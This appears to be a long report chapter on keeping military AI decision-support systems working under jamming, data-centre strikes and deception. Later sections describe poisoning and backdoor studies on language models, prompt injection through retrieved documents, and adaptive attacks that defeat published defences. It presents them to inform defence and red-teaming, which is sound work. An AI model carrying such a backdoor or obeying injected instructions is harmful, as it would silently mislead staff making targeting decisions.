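When a link is intermittent, the software has to store outgoing messages and send them when the link returns. The sending order makes a large difference. Suppose a 10-kilobit-per-second link returns for one minute, long enough to carry 75 kilobytes. The queue contains a 20-megabyte image, 40 updates of one kilobyte each, and five changes to the no-strike list of 200 bytes each. If the software sends the oldest message first and that is the image, the link drops with less than half a per cent of the image sent and nothing else. If it sends the smallest and most urgent messages first, all five changes and all 40 updates get through, using 41 kilobytes and leaving 34 for a small version of the image.

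Each message also needs an identifying number. If the receiver's confirmation is lost, the sender transmits the same message again. Without the number, the receiver could store one sighting of a truck as two and wrongly raise the warehouse's score. Some messages also need an expiry time. A report that a depot exists may still be useful the next day, but a request to fire at a moving vehicle can be dangerous if it arrives an hour late.

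### Two headquarters and one warehouse

Queues work well for messages but do not settle what happens when two separated headquarters change the same record. Suppose a brigade and its division each have a copy of the database and lose contact at 10:00. At 10:05 a patrol tells the division that patients are going in and out of a warehouse, and a division officer marks the building as a clinic. At 10:10 a brigade officer asks the system what the building is.

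While the link is down, the brigade's computer can either return "depot" from its own copy or withhold an answer until the link is restored. It cannot return the division's new answer because it cannot detect whether the division changed the record that morning.

According to the CAP (consistency, availability and partition tolerance) theorem, a database can remain consistent or available, but not both, during a partition, which is a break in the network that separates some computers from others. A consistent database always returns the latest change, and an available one answers every request that reaches a working computer. Eric Brewer proposed the theorem in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002.

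An AI-DSS can handle a loss of communications differently for different functions. It can keep showing a map from the local copy, with a note that the last contact with the division was at 10:00, but withhold clearance for a strike until someone has checked the no-strike list with the division. Jamming can then delay the brigade's strikes, and an opponent will notice this. A commander may accept the risk of delay for strikes on buildings but not for a strike on a rocket launcher in an open field.

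The system still has to merge the two copies after the link returns. The simplest rule is to keep the most recent change. If the brigade relies on an intercepted radio message to confirm at 10:20 that the building is a depot, this rule deletes the division's 10:05 entry about the clinic, even though the brigade knew less than the division. The rule also depends on accurate clocks, and many military clocks get their time from GPS, whose signals the opponent may be jamming or imitating.

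Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), whose theory Marc Shapiro and colleagues set out in 2011, avoid this loss. A CRDT stores data with a merging rule that gives the same result regardless of the order in which changes arrive or how often each one arrives. For example, suppose the division has the set of reports {old record, drone image, patrol report} and the brigade has {old record, drone image, radio message}. The merged set is {old record, drone image, patrol report, radio message}, and merging it with either copy again changes nothing.

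When two headquarters enter different values in a field that can have only one, such as the type of building, the software can keep both entries and ask a person to choose. It detects the conflict by counting the changes each headquarters has made. If each has made a change that the other has not seen, neither entry replaces the other.

The software has to handle the score differently, by recalculating it from the merged reports. With the numbers from the earlier warehouse example, the old record and the drone image together give even odds of a depot, and each further input that favours a depot triples the odds. The patrol's report of patients divides the odds by 5.

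| Database | Inputs since 10:00 | Odds of a depot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division, before merging | Patrol report | 1 × 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Brigade, before merging | Radio message | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.75 |
| Both, after merging | Patrol report and radio message | 1 × 1/5 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.375 |

Keeping the latest score would leave 0.75 in the database. Averaging the two scores would give 0.46, which is also wrong because it gives neither new report its full weight. The software can calculate the correct score, 0.375, only if each copy has kept the individual inputs, so here the brigade needs provenance just to recover from a broken link.

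A CRDT guarantees that the copies match, but not that they are accurate. If a report repeats the old database record under a new number, the merged set will contain both. Merging also comes too late to affect anything that happened during the separation. If the brigade struck the building at 10:30, investigators will want to know what the brigade's screen showed then, and they can find out from the database only if it kept the version from before the merge.

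### Falling back in steps

When links or computers fail, a staff can move to simpler tools in stages instead of losing all its advice at once. The thresholds in the illustrative plan below are invented, and a brigade would have to adjust them in exercises.

| Mode | What the staff still have | When to move down |
|---|---|---|
| Full model on the division's servers | Answers to open questions from all available reports | For five minutes, answers take more than two minutes or half of the test messages fail |
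| Small model in a vehicle | Search and summaries of local reports, with dates | The computer overheats or loses power, or the model gets more than 2 of 20 test questions wrong |
| Fixed rules on a laptop or tablet | Dated sightings on a map, no-strike warnings, fuel and ammunition totals | The devices fail, or the data are too old for the decision |
| Paper and voice | Printed maps, radio reports and the staff's own judgement | No further step |

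The first trigger measures only the service the staff receive. It would have worked at Ivy Mass, where soldiers lost time by first trying to find out whether someone was jamming them. The test questions in the second row have known answers and can reveal a corrupted file or a badly compressed model. They will probably not reveal a model that an opponent has altered to fail on one building.

The system should wait longer before returning to the full model than before switching away from it. If it returned after one minute of good service, an opponent who switched a jammer on and off at random could force it to change modes repeatedly. Requiring 30 minutes of good service would prevent most of these changes. The screen should also show the current mode in large letters, since a small model can write as fluently as a large one.

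A paper backup works only if somebody prepared it before the failure. A brigade could print its map and no-strike list every two hours, which takes little effort and means the copy is at most two hours old when the system fails. Keeping staff able to work from paper is harder. Kunertova warns that staff risk losing skills as they delegate more tasks to machines. A unit that trains with the software every day but with paper only once a year has a final fallback in its written plan but little ability to carry it out.

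### What the NGC2 trials tested

The Army has tried several of these methods in NGC2. The 4th Infantry Division began a series of small exercises called Ivy Sting in August 2025. Ivy Mass followed in spring 2026, and Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise in the California desert, followed in July 2026. The system was a prototype that changed between exercises. Separately, an internal Army memo from September 2025 described an early version as a very high security risk.

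The most direct evidence on working without a link comes from an Ivy Sting exercise. Jackson (2026), in *4ID Forges the Future of War*, quotes a squadron commander whose unit lost contact with the division's cloud because of simulated jamming. The squadron kept tracking the battle and carrying out its tasks, and when the connection returned, data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions between the squadron and the division. Edge computing and synchronisation are supposed to make this possible, but the evidence is one officer's description in an Army publication, with no figures for how long the separation lasted or how many records the two sides had changed in different ways. The second figure matters because the merge was easy if nobody edited the same record.

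The Army's own testers were more cautious. According to GAO, their report on an exercise in January and February 2026 found the transport layer resilient and effective, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity". They deferred tests of the interaction between the data layer and the cloud under DDIL conditions, the part an AI-DSS depends on most.

Ivy Mass added real jamming over a large area. According to Feeney, reports to higher command about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. His figure comes from an official of the centre that supplied some of the disruption, and it shows how often soldiers met interference more than how well they coped with it. For satellite and mobile phone links, the engineers inserted a small device between the vehicle's communications equipment and its antenna cable to imitate jamming without disturbing civilian networks.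 This method also lets testers repeat exactly the same disturbance after a repair.

Capstone 6 was larger still, with about 10,000 participants. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reports that the division's commander told reporters the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions had worked well. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) is more useful because its reporter spent four days at the exercise and spoke with dozens of soldiers. Soldiers found the location tracking and some AI applications helpful. They also described connection problems, applications that lacked some of the data they needed, and overheating equipment, including antennas that some soldiers cooled with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

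A computer that shuts down from heat at 45 degrees leaves the staff without advice, just as one hit by a shell does. A survivability requirement that mentions only attacks would not cover this failure. The simulated threat also had limits. DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, an Army account of the exercise, says that the simulation team was still working on ways to represent very complex DDIL conditions and hoped to have a better model by the next experiment.

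The Army has nevertheless begun to distribute the system. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in September the corps became the first to give up an older network for it. An Army acquisition official told DefenseScoop that it is easier to supply the data and application layers to higher headquarters than to supply radios and edge computers to lower-level units. The units nearest to the jammers may therefore get the complete system last. GAO puts the cost of equipping one division at more than $1 billion and notes that the Army has no detailed schedule for reaching its tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

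These accounts support the claim that units can share a map and keep working for some time when cut off. None of them reports how often the AI gave correct advice, wrong advice or no advice during jamming, and the accuracy of its recommendations in those conditions has not been publicly tested. Sofia and colleagues make a similar point about the wider field, arguing that connectivity and edge methods from cars and factories still need trials under adversarial conditions.

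### Ukraine's Delta and the satellite link

Ukraine has much longer experience under real attack. Its Delta system puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map, and some of its tools use AI to spot vehicles. In February 2023 the government allowed the defence ministry to host Delta's cloud components abroad, to protect them from Russian missiles and cyber attacks. But hosting abroad makes every user depend on a long-distance link, which for many units at the front is Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX.

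Satellite links in Ukraine have failed for different reasons. On the day of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, a cyber attack disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a Viasat satellite. On 24 July 2025, a fault in Starlink's software interrupted the service worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had flown missions without a video feed. Reuters reported that month that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had ordered engineers to cut coverage over part of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX disputed the report.

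A unit that has only this link is affected in much the same way whether a hacker, a programming error or the owner interrupts it. A PACE plan with two satellite terminals from the same company would not have helped in July 2025. The outages show that fighting continues without the link, though with less information. They provide little evidence about Delta's AI tools, because the public statements describe lost video, not the quality of any recommendations.

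### Strikes on commercial data centres

The war with Iran showed that distant servers can still be attacked. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), AWS said the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply. Water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

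AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. A customer who keeps copies in several zones should survive the loss of any one of them. The Emirati region had three zones, and Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes put two out of service. Banks and a ride-hailing company in the Gulf had disruptions. This design suits fires and power cuts, which rarely strike two sites on the same day, but an enemy with many drones can deliberately hit two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers were responsible for their own backups outside the region.

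In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the notice and reports that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline after damage to several zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) confirms permanent losses in both countries. AWS had told customers in the first days after the strikes to move their work elsewhere, so the customers who lost data were those with no copy outside the damaged sites.

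The military effect is much less certain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there, and AWS declined to comment. A US Air Force contractor told reporters that sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, but that some contractor and non-operational data may have been affected. No public evidence shows that a military AI-DSS lost service or data in the strikes.

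When an AI-DSS runs in a commercial cloud, a brigade can keep a compressed model and recent reports in its own vehicles, and the force it belongs to can keep a full copy on another continent. The copies should include the records of past recommendations and their sources. Staff can use new sightings to rebuild a map of enemy positions within days, but not to replace a lost record of what the system showed on the morning of a strike.

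## False inputs and tampered models

False data can mislead a staff while the links, computers and screens all work normally. The system has then lost its integrity, which means that someone has changed or planted data, software or a model without authority. A hash can confirm that a file is unchanged, but the integrity of an AI-DSS requires more, because an intact and correctly signed file may contain coordinates that an opponent falsified at the sensor.

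A lost link is easier to notice than a false report because software can detect it with a timer. If a division sends a brigade a test message every ten seconds and three in a row fail to arrive, the brigade's computer can report an outage without any information about the fighting. A false report arrives on time and in the right format, so the computer needs a second source on the same fact to recognise it. Often there is no second source, so the failure usually triggers no alert.

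Even when the staff notice bad advice, they may not know whether an opponent caused it. Probasco and colleagues describe a model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston, which might not do well in Germany or Russia because the landscape looks different. They add that operators cannot always tell when a model's performance has dropped in this way.

### Spoofed positions and decoys

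A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can jam them, which leaves the receiver without a position, or imitate them, which is called spoofing. A spoofed receiver shows a false position with the usual accuracy figure beside it, so the operator sees a vehicle or target in the wrong place on the map. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, but an opponent can still record them and rebroadcast them with a delay. Many commercial drones use only the open civilian signals.

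The main defence is to compare the reported position with a source that the false signal cannot affect. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software can use these measurements to estimate how far a vehicle has travelled since its last trusted position. The estimate's error grows with time, so this check detects a sudden jump of 300 metres better than a slow drift. A camera can also match landmarks against stored images, and a soldier can check a paper map.

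When several sensors measure the same position, the way the software combines their readings matters a great deal. Suppose five sensors measure a vehicle's distance from a bridge in metres.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 102, 103, 400 | 161.2 | 102 |
| 100, 101, 102, 400, 400 | 220.6 | 102 |
| 100, 101, 400, 400, 400 | 280.2 | 400 |

The median is the middle value after sorting. In the first row, the one false report moves the mean by about 60 metres and barely changes the median. The opponent can move the mean as far as he likes by changing that report, but the median stays between 101 and 102 whatever number he chooses. The median fails when more than half of the reports are false.

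Many fusion programs give more weight to sensors that report smaller errors, which can make the result less accurate than a plain mean. Suppose the four honest sensors in the first row state an error of 10 metres and the false one states an error of 1 metre. The standard method weights each report by one over the square of its stated error, so the false report counts 100 times as much as each honest one. The result is (100 + 101 + 102 + 103 + 100 × 400) / 104, or about 389 metres. A safer program takes each sensor's accuracy from past tests and ignores the error stated in the message.

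The median also relies on the sensors failing independently. If four of the five take their position from the same satellite signals, one spoofer can shift all four to about 400, and the median will exclude the only accurate report.

A decoy works differently because it is a physical object that the sensors record correctly. An inflatable tank looks like a tank in a photograph, and the vision model may give it a high score. The defence is to add other kinds of sensors. A thermal camera may show that the engine is cold, and a radio receiver may pick up none of the traffic that a real unit produces. An opponent can respond by adding a heater and a transmitter, so more sensors make good decoys more expensive but do not rule them out.

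Decoys also weaken the evidence from real targets. In the warehouse example, a picture of trucks tripled the odds of a depot. That figure would be right if trucks stood at 60 per cent of depots and 20 per cent of ordinary warehouses. If the opponent parks trucks at a quarter of the ordinary warehouses that had none, trucks appear at 40 per cent of all ordinary warehouses, and the same picture multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A system that still triples the odds will be too confident about every warehouse in the area, including the real depots.

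### Agreement among computers that may lie

The median protects the staff when all the reports go to one trusted computer. If a brigade keeps its records on several computers, an intruder may take control of one and make it send "depot" to a second computer and "clinic" to a third. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If messages are unsigned, a group needs at least 3f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones.

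A group of three computers is too small to tolerate even one that sends false messages. Suppose computer A sends B and C a message identifying a building, and B and C then compare what they received. B received "depot" from A, but C reports that it received "clinic". Either A sent two different messages or C is misreporting. B receives the same messages in both cases, so no rule can give it the right answer every time.

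A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. If C sends false messages, B receives "depot" from A and D and can follow the majority. If A sends false messages, the other three exchange what they received, end up with the same three messages and reach the same result.

If up to f computers in a group of n may send false answers or none, each computer can wait for only n − f answers. But the missing answers may be from reliable computers with jammed radios, in which case f of the answers that did arrive may be false. The n − 2f correct answers must outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f. Five computers that have to agree among themselves can therefore include only one that sends false answers, while five sensors that report to one trusted computer can include two.

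With signatures, B can prove that A signed two contradictory messages, so much smaller groups are enough if every message arrives within a known time. Jamming makes that timing impossible to guarantee, so the group again needs 3f + 1 members, even with signatures.

This protection also uses bandwidth. If each of four computers sends the others a 200-byte message, one round takes about two seconds on a shared link of 10 kilobits a second. With ten computers, enough to tolerate three that send false messages, a round takes about 14 seconds, and agreement usually requires several rounds. Agreement ensures only that the computers hold the same record, which may still be wrong if all ten share a fault.

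### Images that mislead a classifier

An opponent can also alter an image, or an object in front of the camera, so that a vision model labels it wrongly. Very small changes can work because the model adds up evidence from thousands of pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, by weights with an average size of 0.01 and adds the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, it falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. This can reduce the probability of "truck" from 62 to 38 per cent, although a person would see no difference in the image.

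Changing every pixel requires access to the image file or detailed knowledge of the model. In the field, the opponent more often has to use paint or a printed panel, called an adversarial patch, which must keep working as the angle, distance and light change.

The operator sees an ordinary photograph with a wrong label and, looking closely, will often recognise the truck. Human review is therefore a good defence against false alarms. It helps much less when the software misses something, because no box appears on the map and nobody opens the image.

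A staff can partly close this gap by checking a random sample of images in which the software found nothing. Suppose the opponent has hidden vehicles from the model in 1 of every 200 such images. If people check 100 images a day, they have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden vehicle on the first day and a 97 per cent chance within a week. Sampling can expose a widespread trick, but it will probably miss one that protects a single building.

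Developers can also train the model on altered images, which helps mainly against alterations similar to those in the training set. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The software adds random noise to each of many copies of an image and uses the label that the model gives most often. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 how large an alteration this method can withstand. With a noise level of 0.25 and 90 per cent of the copies labelled "truck", the label cannot change unless the alteration is larger than 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

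The guarantee holds, but only for small changes to the input. A patch that changes 1,000 pixel values by 0.5 each has a size of about 16, which is 50 times the limit. Defences without a proof have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken image defences from top conferences.

### Poisoned training data

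Attackers poison a model by planting false material in the data it learns from or consults. Crude poisoning of the training data makes a model worse at everything, which ordinary tests will show. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally, possibly for months, until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. It then produces whatever the attacker trained it to produce.

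*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish.

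Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, and normally without it, when their training text included 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text. If that were true, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need more than 5,000 for the largest, which learned from about 20 times as much text.

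This backdoor only produced gibberish, however, which an operator would notice at once, so the result would be closer to an outage than to a silent failure. Anthropic's account of the study cautions that the same number may not be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training. There a model learned to obey harmful requests only when they came with a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage survives the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

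Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining text can plant a backdoor in an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

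The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5 per cent of the test prompts when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, and on 92.7 per cent when it was an ordinary file path that contained a company's name. Counting any success in 32 attempts favours the attacker, since an 8 per cent chance on each independent attempt gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one success. But someone who uses an AI-DSS every day will also give a backdoor many chances to activate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones in general tests, so a buyer who measured only accuracy would not have detected the backdoor.

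The ordinary trigger is more worrying for a military system because an attacker could use the name of a town that the brigade's reports often mention, instead of having to get a strange phrase into them. Nobody has shown this with an AI-DSS, and the poison in this experiment made up 0.1 per cent of the text, about 240 times the amount in the 250 documents.

Developers can filter the training data, but the filter has to catch nearly all of the poison. Hu and colleagues recorded some successful attacks on their largest model when only 0.0005 per cent of the text was poisoned. To bring 0.1 per cent down to that level, a filter would have to remove 99.5 per cent of the poison, some of which reads like routine technical notes. Anthropic points out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished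 model. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

### Documents that the system consults

An opponent may also plant a false report in the document store that a language model draws on. The operator then sees a fluent answer that cites this report among its sources.

Strict control over who can add documents is the first defence. The software can also have the model answer from each passage separately, then choose the most common answer. If two of ten passages are false, the correct answer should lead by eight to two, provided the other eight passages are relevant and independent. When the model reads all ten together, one confidently worded passage may outweigh the rest.

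Counting does not help if the search model chooses the wrong passages. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a search model with a backdoor that misdirects it when a question contains a trigger. On those questions, the score for correct answers fell from 54 to 26 per cent, and a large gap remained after the researchers retrained the model on clean examples. They also adapted a clean-up method from image recognition, in which the defender plants a second backdoor and then trains it away in the hope of removing the first one too. This removed only the second backdoor.

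An attacker can also put instructions to the model in a document, which is called prompt injection. A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions to follow and material to read. For example, a captured file could contain an instruction to leave a certain building out of the summary. If the attack works, the operator sees a summary that looks normal but omits the building.

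One defence is to filter documents before the model reads them. Suppose a brigade receives 10,000 documents a day, of which 10 contain hostile instructions, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the hostile documents but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 209 alarms a day, of which only 9 or 10 would be real, and staff may soon stop checking them carefully.

Other defences mark the trusted text with special symbols or repeat the user's question after the documents. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injected instructions and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. Most of these defences had stopped nearly all attacks in their original papers, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. A fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent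 of the time against marking and repetition, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

These attackers had large computing budgets and could try again after every failure. An opponent usually cannot send test questions to a brigade's closed network, which gives the defender an advantage. But the opponent may be able to practise on a similar public model or on a computer from a captured vehicle. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) studies both situations for agents that browse the web. One group of attackers can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, and another can only reuse pages that worked on a different agent. The paper also cites a study in which attackers got past all eight defences they tried.

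A more dependable approach is to accept that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. One model reads the untrusted documents but may only fill in fixed fields, such as date, place and type of building. A separate program, which never reads the documents, controls which actions the system takes. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works broadly this way. A hostile document can still put a false building type in the field, but it cannot make the system delete a record or send a message. This solves only part of the problem for an AI-DSS, because its main product is information.

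### Signed models, inventories and attestation

An intruder who can reach the brigade's computers can replace the model's file, so he may not need to poison any data. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, explains that checks on incoming data do not reveal the replacement because the input is normal and the fault is in the weights. Limits imposed from outside the model still work. For example, if someone has altered a language model so that it never stops writing, a separate program can cut off its answer after a set length.

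To prevent simple replacement of the model, the developer signs the hash of the approved version, and each vehicle's computer loads only files with a valid signature. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the computer also needs a current list of approved versions.

A component inventory lists every model, dataset and software library in the system, with its version, supplier and hash. It makes the response to an attack much faster, although it does not detect the attack. If somebody discovers a backdoor in one search model, the force can find within minutes every vehicle that runs it. Vague entries make the inventory less useful, because a dataset listed only as "public web text" could contain 250 poisoned pages without the entry showing it.

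Signatures and inventories record what a computer should be running. Remote attestation lets another computer check what it has actually loaded, in four steps:

1. When the computer starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it.
2. A security chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds and stores the result. A later program cannot restore an earlier value without restarting the computer.
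3. The division sends a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the stored value. The random number prevents an intruder from sending a recording of an old, honest answer.
4. The division compares the stored value with the one that the approved software would produce.

The answer is only a few hundred bytes, so it can be sent over a poor link. But attestation covers only the moment of loading, and an intruder may take over a program once it is running. Attestation also cannot show that the approved model is good. If someone poisoned the model before the developer signed it, every check still succeeds.

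Attestation can also slow repairs. The improvised update that helped Ukrainian drones recognise new Russian camouflage would have failed the check until someone with authority signed it. A force that wants both protection and speed needs someone who can test and sign an update within hours, even at night or when the link to headquarters is down.

### Missing and contradictory reports

None of these defences stops every false report, so it matters how a language model handles the ones that get through. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested this with 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, without the real names. They chose nine models:

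- three large commercial ones: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- three large ones with public weights: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick
- three small enough for a laptop: Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

Each model proposed a course of action and received up to 10 points for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops. The researchers converted the points to a score between 0 and 1. They then repeated the scenarios with some sentences missing, and again with some facts replaced by conflicting reports from sources that looked credible.

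Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.84 on the complete scenarios. Its score fell to 0.82 with 20 per cent of the information missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent missing, and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. When 40 per cent of the information was contradictory, it scored 0.48, a drop of 0.36 points, compared with 0.10 when the same share was missing. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06 with 40 per cent contradictory information, but this drop is less informative because its score was already very low.

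The written answers help explain these results. When much of the information was missing, the models seldom asked for more or became more cautious. They often based the whole plan on whatever remained, such as a comparison of troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one version and ignore the other, so a commander who read the plan would not learn that the reports disagreed.

Plans from the small models, the kind a vehicle could run during an outage, also broke the laws of war much more often. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 31 per cent of the legal constraints at full precision and only 7.5 per cent after compression to 4 bits. Asking models to reason step by step raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five that had this feature, which is far too little to make a small model safe.

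WARBENCH has several weaknesses as a measure of an AI-DSS. Its judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. They graded answers using checklists written by military lawyers, and in a trial on 27 scenarios they matched human experts in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. This agreement is reasonable, but the sample was small and the trial covered legal judgements, while the main scores for missing and contradictory reports concern tactics.

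The two conditions also differ in more than whether the reports contain a contradiction, because replacing a fact removes the true version and adds a false one. Nothing in the scenario may sometimes show which version is true, and even a perfect planner would then lose points. Without scores from human officers who read the same damaged reports, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the models. The researchers also chose at random which information to change, while an opponent would choose the facts that matter most. The models were tested without a staff to question them or a record of where each report came from. The results support only the limited conclusion that these models should not have to resolve conflicts between reports by themselves. An AI-DSS could show both versions, with their sources, to a person.

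### Testing by attack

Ordinary acceptance tests reveal little about these attacks. The Pentagon rates new technology on a scale from 1 to 9, where level 7 means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that an AI system can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also does not account for the quality of that data or how easily false data can fool the system. The paper proposes five further criteria, including one for data and one for the system's users.

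A better test uses a red team, a group with permission to attack the system as an opponent would. The findings of Nasr and colleagues suggest that the team should know how the defence works and be free to change its methods after each failure. A team that runs through a fixed list of attacks will probably report a misleadingly low success rate, near 1 per cent.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, is trying to build such a team through a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. DARPA's *SABER* says that researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or under very controlled conditions, and that the risks to systems in the field "remain largely unknown". A patch that fools a camera in a laboratory may fail in dust and rain, but an opponent who combines a patch with jamming and a computer intrusion may do more harm than any single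 experiment has shown.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with repeated exercises. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme starts with four months of planning, then nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles. The teams then repeat the exercises with drones and write up their methods. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model. He also listed the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and communication links as weak points.

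The work is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a February 2026 contract worth $3.9 million for techniques that include electronic warfare and cyber attacks. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so its work should continue into 2028. Sofia and colleagues want European forces to begin adversarial testing in 2026 or 2027 and to have an open robustness benchmark by 2029.

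SABER will probably give the best public evidence yet on how well these attacks work outside the laboratory. But it tests self-steering vehicles and drones, whose wrong turns are easy to see. A headquarters system that ranks buildings from images, reports and old records can rank a building wrongly for weeks before anyone checks it.

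## What traceability means and who requires it

If a headquarters discovers that its AI-DSS has listed a clinic as a depot for three weeks, staff can correct the entry in a minute. Finding out which report or model caused the error, and which other buildings it affects, takes much longer and may be impossible without good records. Western armed forces have promised since 2020 that their AI will be traceable, but their definitions of traceability differ.

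### Three definitions

"Traceable" is one of five ethical principles for AI that the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020. It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, and it calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle applies more to the system as a whole than to any single output. A developer could meet most of it by thoroughly documenting the model's training and tests, even if no record existed of what the system showed a particular officer at a particular time.

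The phrase "relevant personnel" is also vague. The advisory board that proposed the principles in 2019 had written "technical experts", which would leave out most people who use an AI-DSS. The adopted wording probably includes an intelligence officer, but it doesn't specify how much she has to understand.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy combines explainability and traceability in one principle. Applications have to be appropriately understandable and transparent, and NATO or its members should have ways to verify them. The drawback is that a member could treat a readable explanation as proof of traceability.

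Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025), from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, propose a more demanding definition in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*. They argue that a user must be able to understand both a result and the process that led to it. If a system has several layers, such as a vision model whose labels go into a set of fixed rules, this applies to each layer and to the combination. Their definition also includes monitoring, auditing, logging and responsibility for errors.

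Anneken and colleagues acknowledge that transparency across all the layers is "highly challenging". Their definition is also so broad that a force could fail it in very different ways. A brigade that had lost its reports would lack traceability, and so would one that had kept every report but could not interpret its model, though they would need different remedies. For an investigation, it is more useful to ask whether people can trace a particular recommendation back to its origins, and to treat understanding as a separate property.

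### Data, model and human decision

A recommendation has three chains of origin, and any one can break while the others stay intact. The data chain links the recommendation to the images, messages and reports behind it, and shows who collected them, when, and what happened to them afterward. In the warehouse example, this chain would show that the author of the human report had copied the database record.

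The model chain identifies the software that turned those data into a score. It includes the version of the weights, any compression, the settings, the instructions to the model, and who approved that version for use.

The human chain records who asked the question, what the screen showed, who approved the strike and what else that person knew. A database that stores only the word "approved" doesn't show whether the approval came after four seconds or after 40 minutes of checking.

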